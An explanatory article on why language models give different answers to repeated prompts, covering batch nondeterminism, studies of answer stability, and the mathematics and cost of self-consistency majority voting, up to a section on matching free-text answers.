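# Self-consistency sampling and self-review in large language models: what they do for the stability of repeated answers, and where they fail

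## Why a language model can answer the same question differently

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Chatbots, coding agents and automated graders run on these models. If a model is asked the same question twice, word for word, its two answers may differ, sometimes only in phrasing and sometimes in substance.

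Developers commonly use two methods to make a model's output more dependable. Self-consistency samples many answers and returns the most frequent one. Self-review has the model check its own answer and keep or change it. "Dependable" can mean that the samples within one vote agree, that the whole procedure gives the same result when someone runs it again, or that the result is right. A procedure can have any of these properties without the others.

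### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are then converted to probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z is the score and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

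Temperature controls how much randomness enters each draw. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, so software implements a temperature of zero by always picking the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

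A single draw rarely matters much, but an answer takes hundreds of draws, and each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. Most current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and this gives small differences more text in which to grow. One run may set up an equation while another tries out numbers. Both may still reach the same result, so final answers vary less than the text that leads to them.

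The probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the chains that end in it. A fixed prompt therefore has an answer distribution, which gives the probability of each possible final answer. The most probable one is the modal answer. For a simple sum, one number may have nearly all the probability, while for a contested legal question the probability may be split 70 to 30 between two answers. Each run draws one answer from this distribution, so a user who sees a single answer cannot tell which kind of distribution it came from.

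Many current models no longer let users set the temperature to zero. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is "none", and at any other effort the request fails. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, documents that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error. Users cannot always turn reasoning off, either. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists thinking as permanently on, with only its depth adjustable.

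### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero, where that is possible, does not guarantee identical answers, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Horace He tested this for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

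The problem starts with rounding, because computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a longer sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. A model computes every logit through a very long series of such sums.

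That explains why order matters, but not why the order would change from one run to the next. The computation behind a language model's next token normally contains no operation whose order depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. A popular explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the numbers are added in that order, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this account incomplete. As a counterexample, Thinking Machines Lab points out that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that match to the last bit.

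What does change is the company a request keeps:

1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because this makes far better use of the hardware. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is at that moment.
2. The kernels, the small GPU programs that do the multiplying and adding, divide up the work according to the batch. With many requests, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With few, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits a single request's sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end.
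3. The same numbers, grouped differently, round differently, and the request's logits shift by a tiny amount.
4. Where the two leading tokens are almost tied, the shift can reverse their order, and greedy decoding picks the other one.
5. Every later token now follows from a different text.

The server is deterministic, in that the same set of requests would give the same outputs again. But each user doesn't control or see the other requests, so the result looks random to them.

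How often does a token flip in this way? Very seldom, and that turns out to be often enough. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences through a small model alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 lay among the 4.3% of positions where the two best logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the sequences alone a second time produced no flips at all, which points to the batch as the cause. If flips at that rate struck independently, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems, 53.8% of the texts generated before any corrective training differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. (Those tests used a coarser number format, which makes flips more common.)

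Their results also show that someone who tests their own system at only one sequence length could wrongly conclude that it has no batch effect. With sequences of exactly 512 tokens, one model showed no effect at any of the three batch sizes they tried, but at 384 tokens the effect appeared at two of them.

A model can change the text of its response without changing the final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran two open models on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. The load changed the text on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points. These problems are easy for such models, which put most of the probability on one answer, and most changes in the text still lead to it. The same stability is not guaranteed on questions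 where the probability is split between answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token probabilities, with numerical variation having a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What batch-invariant kernels achieve, and their price

The direct fix is a kernel that adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improving one kernel.

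Others soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used engine for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. In 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always gave one. However, one request that needs determinism can slow others on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop in throughput when one such request forced its whole batch of 11 through the slower kernels.

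The latest designs are meant to keep the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and leaves the arithmetic unchanged. This adds 5.4% to 6.9% to response time, while the batch-invariant kernels of vLLM, another popular engine, more than double it. Xin and colleagues fix only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. The slowdown is now small enough that people who run their own servers have little reason to go without determinism. However, the guarantee holds only for one model on one hardware set-up with one configuration, and customers of a hosted model cannot impose it.

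Determinism makes a single draw repeatable but does not change the distribution of answers. LMSYS extended the method to temperatures above zero by letting the user supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Suppose a model gives one answer to a prompt 70% of the time and another answer 30% of the time. With a fixed seed, it returns the same answer every time, but about 30% of seeds would produce the less likely answer. This repeatability is very useful for debugging, but it does not show how strongly the model favours its answer.

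### Counting how often an answer changes

Measuring that firmness requires repeated runs in which the randomness can vary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, use the simplest count. They ask the same question 20 times, and if 14 runs favour one party and 6 the other, the stability is 14/20, or 70%. The flip rate is the remaining 30%, the share of runs that depart from the most frequent answer.

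Agreement is calculated the same way, but it describes the samples within a single vote. If the 20 runs are the samples in one vote, their agreement is 14/20, or 70%, and the vote produces one answer. The vote's stability is how often a new vote with 20 fresh samples produces that same answer, and it can be much higher than 70%.

Some studies report a third number, the chance that two runs give different answers. It exceeds the flip rate whenever a model's answers are split between two options. If the split is 70 to 30, two independent runs differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

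The number of runs also affects how stable an answer appears. A question with a true flip rate of 3% will give 20 identical answers in more than half of all 20-run tests. A "perfectly stable" result therefore means only that the answer didn't change in the runs tested.

### How unstable answers are on hard questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which the three judges had split two to one, because they wanted questions on which competent people disagree. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not recognise the case. The question was always which party should prevail. They then asked each of three leading 2024 models every question 20 times, at temperature zero and with every other available setting chosen to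 reduce randomness.

Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). Questions that were unstable for one model were mostly stable for the others. Only 24 were unstable for all three, though that is more than the 11.5 expected if the models' instabilities were unrelated. So instability depends partly on how hard the question is, but mostly on the model. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same considerations, much as the judges had.

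The study also gives reason to doubt the common assumption that temperature is the main cause. OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1.0, so its draws are fully random, yet o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received (28%), probably a smaller share than GPT-4o at temperature zero. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way. Still, how the probability is spread over the answers seems to matter more here than how the software draws from it.

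These models are now old. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested current models as research agents. Each data set contained 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight candidate predictors. The agent wrote and ran its own analysis code, then concluded whether its forecasts would beat the historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the data sets. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions in 12% of cases for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. For Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, all three runs agreed in 45% of the data sets without a signal and 15% of those with one. These figures imply that two Qwen3-32B runs disagreed about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each conclusion were a coin toss.

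The difference between 12% and the 43% for GPT-4o doesn't measure how much instability has fallen, because Liu counted disagreeing pairs, the legal study counted any question with even one stray answer in 20, and the tasks have little in common. The newer figures do show that instability persists in models far stronger than those of 2024.

In long tasks like these, part of the variation comes from choices the instructions leave open. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse public appointments in a Canadian province, ten times under each of 48 configurations. Even at temperature zero, identical settings did not reliably give identical results. The estimated slopes fell into clusters and differed in size and even in sign. The code behind them differed in how it sorted records, handled missing values and selected rows, and these differences affected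 every later step. Most runs still found no statistically significant relationship, so here again the conclusions varied less than the analyses that led to them.

### Stable totals, unstable cases

All these studies count changes case by case. Many evaluations report only a total, such as accuracy or the number of items accepted, which can stay the same when individual results change in opposite directions.

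Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, caught this in a real piece of work. They were reviewing research on the social meaning of gaze and had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 titles and abstracts into those worth reading in full and those to drop. Then they ran the same procedure again. Judged by the totals, the two runs were almost interchangeable:

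| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 493 | 509 |
| Eligible papers among them (of 316 known) | 261 | 262 |

Yet the two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. The first run alone kept 39 of them and the second alone kept 55, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals. Among the eligible papers they cancelled almost exactly, with 14 selected only in the first run and 15 only in the second. A review team that relied on one run would have missed the eligible papers selected only in the other, and could not have detected the loss from any summary statistic.

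The two human screening procedures in the same study, one carried out by a single researcher and the other by a team of four assistants, agreed on only 72.8% of the records. Those procedures involved different people, whereas the GPT-5.4 runs were nominally the same procedure done twice, through a public web interface that its operator may change without notice. In a literature review, the decision on each record matters, as each decision does in a court or a loan office. Someone who only wants to rank two models by average score can tolerate many individual answers changing between runs.

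### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Repeated runs show whether an answer is stable. Whether it is right is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur.

| | Modal answer right | Modal answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | A school maths problem that a model solves correctly at every server load | An eligible paper that GPT-5.4 drops in both runs, as happened with 40 of the 316 |
| **Unstable** | A legal question on which 14 of 20 runs favour the party that won in court | A legal question on which 14 of 20 runs favour the party that lost |

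A model can give stable but wrong answers to many questions. Claude 3.5 was by far the steadiest model in the legal study, but its answers matched the court's outcome only 52.89% of the time. Even if its answers to the unstable questions had all been wrong, it would still have backed the losing party 20 times out of 20 on at least 37% of the 500 questions. The court's outcome is an unreliable standard of truth here, since one judge in three dissented in every case. But a reader who took 20 identical answers as near-certainty would have been badly misled about how these cases came out.

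The two unstable cells have the same 14-to-6 split but call for opposite treatment. A majority vote pushes the output towards the most common answer, which removes the 6 wrong answers on the first legal question but the 6 right answers on the second.

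## Taking a vote over sampled reasoning paths

Self-consistency is a procedure for taking that majority vote. It requires more computing, but no extra training or answer key. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), when researchers normally decoded a chain of thought greedily.

### The procedure

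1. Give the model the question, with a prompt that makes it reason before it answers.
2. Sample m complete responses independently, at a temperature above zero so that the chains of thought differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each response. Call these answers a₁ to aₘ.
4. Count them and return the most frequent one, breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as a random choice.

As a formula, the result is

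â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if response i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and arg max picks the answer with the largest sum.

For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is" as the answer. Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but with free text, someone first has to decide which answers count as the same.

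A vote can return a different answer from greedy decoding with the same model and prompt. Greedy decoding follows one chain, while the vote estimates the total probability of all the chains that end in each answer. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 5% and ends in 40, while thirty other chains have 2% each and end in 25. Greedy decoding may well produce 40, although 25 has at least 60% of the probability.

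An example in the 2022 paper has these same two answers. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. The sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and another by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

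### The results of 2022

The best-known result is for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while a vote over 40 chains sampled at a temperature of 0.7 solved 74.4% on average over ten runs. The gain in percentage points was smaller for much weaker models such as UL2-20B, which went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting helps because correct chains of thought tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning varies, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that chain, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, practically the same as a plain count, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its chains, correct or not. Varying the prompt improved accuracy much less than varying the reasoning.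 With LaMDA-137B, another Google model, a vote over greedy answers to 40 reorderings of the examples in the prompt raised the GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

All these gains are measured against greedy decoding, not against a single random sample. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2-20B got 23.6% right with greedy decoding, 19.7% with a single random sample and 24.9% with a vote of five. The single sample scored 3.9 points below greedy decoding, which is more than the spread between runs (about 2.5 points), while the vote of five scored only 1.3 points above it. On this test, the first few votes mostly recovered accuracy lost through random sampling.

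### Where a growing vote ends up

Let pₐ be the probability that a single run gives answer a. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for a approaches pₐ as the number of samples grows. The vote therefore converges on the modal answer, the one with the largest pₐ, unless two or more answers tie exactly for first place. In that case the winner remains random however many samples are drawn.

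The stability of the vote therefore approaches 100% on every question without such a tie. Accuracy on a single question approaches 100% if the modal answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Over a set of questions, accuracy approaches the share whose modal answer is right.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" because it reinforces the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. They sampled answers from gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. For both models, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems. Drawing more samples for those problems only makes the wrong result more certain.

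When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses the simplest model of voting, in which each problem has a fixed probability p of a correct answer. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote goes to 1 if p is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below, slowly when p is close to 0.5. This threshold assumes that all wrong answers are counted together as one.

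Single-run accuracy is not enough to predict the result of a vote, which also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each, the right answer wins more than 99% of 100-sample votes. If one wrong answer has 40% and three others have 10% each, the right answer loses almost every vote when the number of samples is large enough.

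Voting can also improve stability much more than accuracy. Suppose every question in a set has two possible answers, which the model gives 70% and 30% of the time, and the more frequent answer is right on 60% of the questions. Single runs are then right 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and votes over very many runs are right 60% of the time, a gain of 6 points. Meanwhile, the chance that two repetitions agree on a question rises from 58% to nearly 100%.

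### A 70/30 question worked through

The 58% is the chance that two single runs both give the likelier answer (0.7²) plus the chance that both give the other one (0.3²).

For votes of five, the likelier answer wins if it gets five, four or three of the samples:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

Two such votes agree with probability 0.837² + 0.163², or about 73%. The same calculation for larger votes gives:

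| Samples per vote | Two votes agree | Accuracy if the 70% answer is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 73% | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 86% | 92% | 8% |
| 21 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 41 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The stability of a vote doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Two votes of 11 samples each agree 86% of the time, whether the vote is right 92% of the time or 8% of the time. If a second vote gives the same result, that result is probably the model's most common answer, which may still be wrong.

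Agreement within the vote, by contrast, does not tend to rise with the number of samples. A typical 41-sample vote on this question splits about 29 to 12, or roughly 70% agreement. A vote of 1,000 samples would show about the same agreement, measured more precisely.

When there are only two possible answers and a coin toss breaks ties, adding one sample to an odd number of samples doesn't improve the vote. If a single run returns the likelier answer 70% of the time, so does a vote of two (0.49 for two votes for it, plus half of the 0.42 for a tie). Likewise, a vote of six is no better than a vote of five.

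How much voting stabilizes a set of answers depends on how the disagreement is spread across questions, which an average doesn't show. In Liu's test of research agents, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reached opposite conclusions in 12% of cases. If the agent's conclusions split about 94 to 6 on every data set, majority votes of three runs would disagree with each other only about 2% of the time. But the same 12% would result if the agent were perfectly consistent on 76% of the data sets and equally likely to reach either conclusion on the rest, and then voting would not reduce the disagreement. Distinguishing these cases requires running each question more than the three times used in that test.

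### Measured gains in stability

Most studies of voting report accuracy, but *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measured stability directly by running OpenAI models 50 times on five kinds of finance and accounting task.

They tested voting on the task of sorting sentences from the statements of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, into five classes from "dovish" (favouring lower rates) to "hawkish". They kept only the sentences on which the 50 runs had disagreed. To simulate a vote, they drew between 2 and 20 of those 50 outputs at random and took the majority label. They simulated 50 votes of each size.

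Most of the gain came from the first few runs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the average share of votes giving a sentence's most common label rose from about 86% to 94% when each vote combined three to five runs. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 82% to 91%. Wang and Wang also applied a much stricter test, counting the sentences on which all 50 votes were identical. With five runs per vote, the share of sentences that passed rose from 25% to about 65% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and from almost zero to 55% for GPT-4o-mini. A sentence whose individual runs split 90/10 between two labels would pass this test about 65% of the time with five runs per vote.

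With votes of 20, the shares were about 85% and 78%. These figures are somewhat higher than fresh runs would give, because all the votes drew on the same 50 outputs. Two votes of 20 had eight outputs in common on average, while votes of five hardly overlapped.

The overlap also shows in a related test, where Wang and Wang averaged the lengths of summaries instead of voting. Two single summaries of a document differed in length by about 8.5%, averages of five by about 3%, and averages of 20 by about 1.5%. Averages of 20 independent runs should differ by about 1.9%. The observed difference is smaller because both averages came from the same pool of 50 runs. This does not change the conclusion about small numbers of runs.

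Voting did not always improve accuracy. Wang and Wang measured accuracy on another task, judging the sentiment of sentences from financial news. They chose sentences on which at least 75% of the human experts agreed but the model's own runs disagreed. They used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and ranges from 0 to 1. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from about 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from about 0.28 to below 0.23.

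Wang and Wang suggest that older models may have rigid decision boundaries, which voting cannot improve. A simpler explanation is that voting converges on the model's most common answer. A score of 0.28 is below what random guessing would score on three equally common classes, so GPT-3.5-turbo's usual label for these sentences must often have been wrong, and voting returned that label more reliably. Because Wang and Wang balanced the classes with synthetic examples, the direction of the change is more informative than the exact scores. Both models are now old, but this mechanism does not depend on a model's age.

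### How many samples one question needs

The number depends mainly on how close the runner-up is. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put this into a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and define the margin as

m = (√p₁ − √p₂)².

A vote of x samples then misses the modal answer with probability at most exp(−x(m + ε)), where ε shrinks towards zero as x grows. The chance of a miss therefore falls exponentially with the number of samples, at a rate set by the margin.

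The square roots come from a short argument about a contest between the two leading answers:

1. Start with the number 1. Multiply it by r for every vote for the runner-up and divide it by r for every vote for the leader, where r is some number above 1. The result is at least 1 exactly when the runner-up ties or wins.
2. Each sample multiplies the expected value by 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁/r + p₂r. After x independent samples, the expected value is that expression to the power x.
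3. The probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 cannot exceed its expected value, so this power is an upper limit on the chance that the runner-up ties or wins.
4. The limit is tightest at r = √(p₁/p₂), where the expression becomes 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)², or 1 − m. And (1 − m)ˣ is never more than exp(−xm).

The number of samples needed rises steeply as the split between answers approaches even. To return the modal answer at least 99% of the time, a vote on a two-answer question needs 5 samples when the split is 90/10, 31 when it is 70/30, and about 540 when it is 55/45.

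The formula also fits real models. Feng and colleagues estimated margins for three open models from 100 samples per question and compared them with how quickly the votes settled. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1.00 in the four combinations of model and test that they highlight. Their proof also covers questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. For those questions, the same formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the vote is right.

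### Why a whole test improves slowly

Although voting improves exponentially on each question, it improves more slowly than that across a set of questions. The easy questions settle after a few samples, and almost all the remaining misses then come from questions whose top answers are nearly tied.

Feng and colleagues calculate the average miss rate by integrating exp(−mx) over the distribution of margins m in the set. The result depends on how many questions have margins close to zero. Small margins are common because the margin is the square of the gap √p₁ − √p₂. If this gap is spread evenly near zero, the density of margins there is proportional to 1/√m, and the average miss rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to 1/√x. Halving the miss rate therefore takes four times as many samples.

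In their experiments, the power law fitted very well on questions whose most common answer was right and less well on the others. When they combined both kinds of question, the power law still held for tests with free numerical answers, but on multiple-choice tests the error often rose and fell as the number of votes increased.

The slow improvement results partly from giving every question the same number of samples. Feng and colleagues show that if all the margins were known in advance, the best plan would give a question with margin m ln(m/λ)/m samples if m is above a cutoff λ, and none otherwise. The total number of samples available determines λ. Under this plan, the closest ties get no samples, because one more would hardly help, and clear cases get few. Questions with a margin about 2.7 times the cutoff get the most. For the 1/√m distribution, the miss rate then falls in proportion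 to 1/x, so halving it takes only twice as many samples. Li and Long derive a similar rule for accuracy, which concentrates the samples on contestable questions where the right answer is ahead.

A few samples give a rough estimate of the margins, which aren't known in advance. *PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to optimise stability, measured as the chance that a vote with a limited budget matches the result of an unlimited vote. If that chance is s, two limited votes agree at least s² of the time. When questions arrive one at a time, the system draws four answers to each and checks the pattern, such as four alike or two against two. It then sets the question's budget according to how similar questions behaved in a training set. When all the questions are available from the start, it can add samples one at a time to whichever question the next sample is likely to help most.

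On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the system matched the full-budget vote on every question with fewer samples than an even split. It used up to 55% fewer when questions came one at a time and up to 75% fewer when all the questions were available at once. Many of the matched answers could still be wrong, because the measure compares them with the model's own most common answer.

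### Stopping when the votes agree

A simpler way to save samples is adaptive self-consistency, a 2023 method that draws them one at a time. After each sample, it uses the vote counts n₁ and n₂ of the two leading answers to compute the probability that the runner-up is actually the more likely of the two, assuming that every split between them was equally plausible before sampling. Sampling stops when this probability drops below a threshold or the budget runs out.

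With a threshold of 5%, the rule stops at 4 votes to 0, where the probability is 3.1%. The leader needs 6 votes if the runner-up has 1, and 8 if the runner-up has 2.

Early stopping makes answers less stable on close questions. With a 55/45 split, the first four samples agree about 13% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases they agree on the less likely answer. A stricter threshold reduces the problem but requires more samples. Early stopping also adds waiting time, because a fixed number of samples can run in parallel, while checking each sample before drawing the next means running them one at a time.

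Another method, early-stopping self-consistency, draws samples in small groups and stops at the first group whose members all agree. It returns that group's answer even if earlier groups favoured a different one, which Feng and colleagues criticise. Their method, Blend-ASC, shares one sampling budget across all questions and gives each new sample to a question whose leading answer is least certain. It starts with the criterion from adaptive self-consistency, which works well with few samples, and gradually shifts to a more conservative one that is provably efficient with many.

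At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a fixed 64-sample vote with 6.8 times fewer samples on average. It needed 6 to 26 samples per question, depending on the model and the test. At a temperature of 1.0, where answers vary more, it used 3.1 times fewer. Feng and colleagues measured both savings only on questions whose most common answer was right, by resampling from 100 stored answers to each question. In real use, the method will also spend samples settling questions whose most common answer is wrong, because it cannot detect them.

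Other methods use more than the vote count. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that voting keeps only the final answer from each chain, although the model also computes a probability for each possible answer at that point. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the model's confidence to the stopping rule. On GSM8K with the small open model Gemma-3-4B, this used about 70% less computation than a vote over a fixed number of chains. In a separate comparison on three other models and two maths tests, the confidence-based rule used less computation than stopping by counts alone in all six cases, but was less accurate in five, by at most 0.74 percentage points.

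### When extra samples stop paying

Even in 2022, most of the improvement came from the first few chains, and Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10. Stronger models have less to gain. *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 chains. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and by 1.6 points on MATH-500. It levelled off early and, in some configurations, fell at high sample counts, while token use grew almost in proportion to the number of chains.

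A plateau is expected for a strong model because voting converges on the modal answer. On most questions, the model already assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer, so voting has little to correct. Many of the remaining errors are modal answers, which voting would confirm.

The paper attributes the declines to noise from the additional chains on problems the models already solve reliably. That explanation is doubtful for a plain vote over independent samples, because extra samples make the model's most probable answer more likely to win, and on such problems that answer is correct. A decline is more likely to come from questions where the most probable answer is wrong, from chance, or from a way of combining the chains that does more than count votes.

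The paper recommends reserving multiple samples for problems that a single run cannot solve reliably. This is sensible if only accuracy matters, but extra samples can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time to each question in a set, and the more likely answer is correct for exactly half the questions. Accuracy averages 50% however many samples are taken, but two separate majority votes over 11 samples each agree on 86% of the questions, compared with 58% for two single runs. That consistency may be worth paying for when two applicants with identical files must get the same decision.

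Measuring how a larger vote affects accuracy on a given task requires examples with known answers, but a setting chosen because it did best on those examples will look better than it is. Li and Long compared 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, picked the one with the fewest errors, and computed a standard 95% upper limit for its error rate from the same examples. On fresh problems, the error rate exceeded that limit in 22.5% of their trials. To correct for this, they assign each configuration a weight before looking at any data, then widen the limit according to the weight of the one chosen. When they chose between votes of 1, 3, 5 and 9 samples, the selected setting had an error rate of 3.9% on fresh problems, and the widened limit was 10.9%.

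## Deciding whether two free-text answers agree

Voting on free-text answers requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, and the choice of rule can change which answer wins.

Suppose a bank asks a model five times whether to grant a loan and gets these answers:

1. "Approve the loan, because the income is steady."
2. "The income is steady, so approve the loan."
3. "Refuse the loan, because the debts are too high."
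4. "Refuse the loan, because the applicant missed two payments."
5. "Refuse the loan, because the deposit is too small."

| Rule | Groups | Winner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Five groups of one | None (five-way tie) | 20% |
| Same meaning | 1 and 2 together; 3, 4 and 5 each alone | Approve | 40% |
| Same recommendation | 1 and 2 together; 3, 4 and 5 together | Refuse | 60% |

With the same five samples, the bank would approve the loan under one rule and refuse it under another. The decision on whether to lend should be based on the recommendations. Three of the five runs recommended against the loan, but the meaning rule splits them according to their reasons, which hides the majority.

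Stability also depends on which rule is used. If one run gives answer 3 and the next gives answer 4, the output has changed under the meaning rule but not under the recommendation rule.

### Extracting a short answer

The simplest approach is to reduce the responses to short answers before comparing them. The model is instructed to end each response with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:", followed by its answer. Software then extracts the answer with a search pattern and converts it to a standard form.

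In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) sets out a separate rule for each type of answer. For numbers, the software strips currency symbols and thousands separators and ignores differences smaller than about one part in a million. For short texts, it ignores capitals, punctuation and articles. For dates, a missing month or day matches any value.

Under the date rule, "2000" matches both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000", but those two dates don't match each other. The agreement score can therefore depend on the order of the answers if the software groups them by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If "2000" comes first, all three answers land in one group and agreement is 100%. If "1 January 2000" comes first, "2 February 2000" ends up in a separate group and agreement is 67%. Chejarla's system avoids this problem by comparing every other answer with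 one fixed answer instead of forming groups.

Extracting answers from free text with search patterns often fails. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 36 open models and 15 tasks. It judged correctness by a language model's grades, which matched those of human graders 97.5% of the time. Although the prompt specified the answer format, Llama-3 70B broke it in over 60% of its answers to open-ended maths problems. Pattern-based scoring understated its accuracy on those problems by 30.4 percentage points, 29.0 of them because the answers could not be extracted. When Gemma-3 27B had to find an answer in a passage, it almost always followed the format, but the scoring still understated its accuracy by 28.7 points, largely because its answers were too wordy to match the reference. These tests compared responses with a reference answer, but a vote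 that compares responses with each other can miss matches in the same way.

Differences in number format can also hide agreement. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available pattern for scoring maths answers in several languages. The pattern treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so "1.000", meaning a thousand, becomes 1. If half the samples gave "1000" and half "1.000", a unanimous vote would be counted as an even split.

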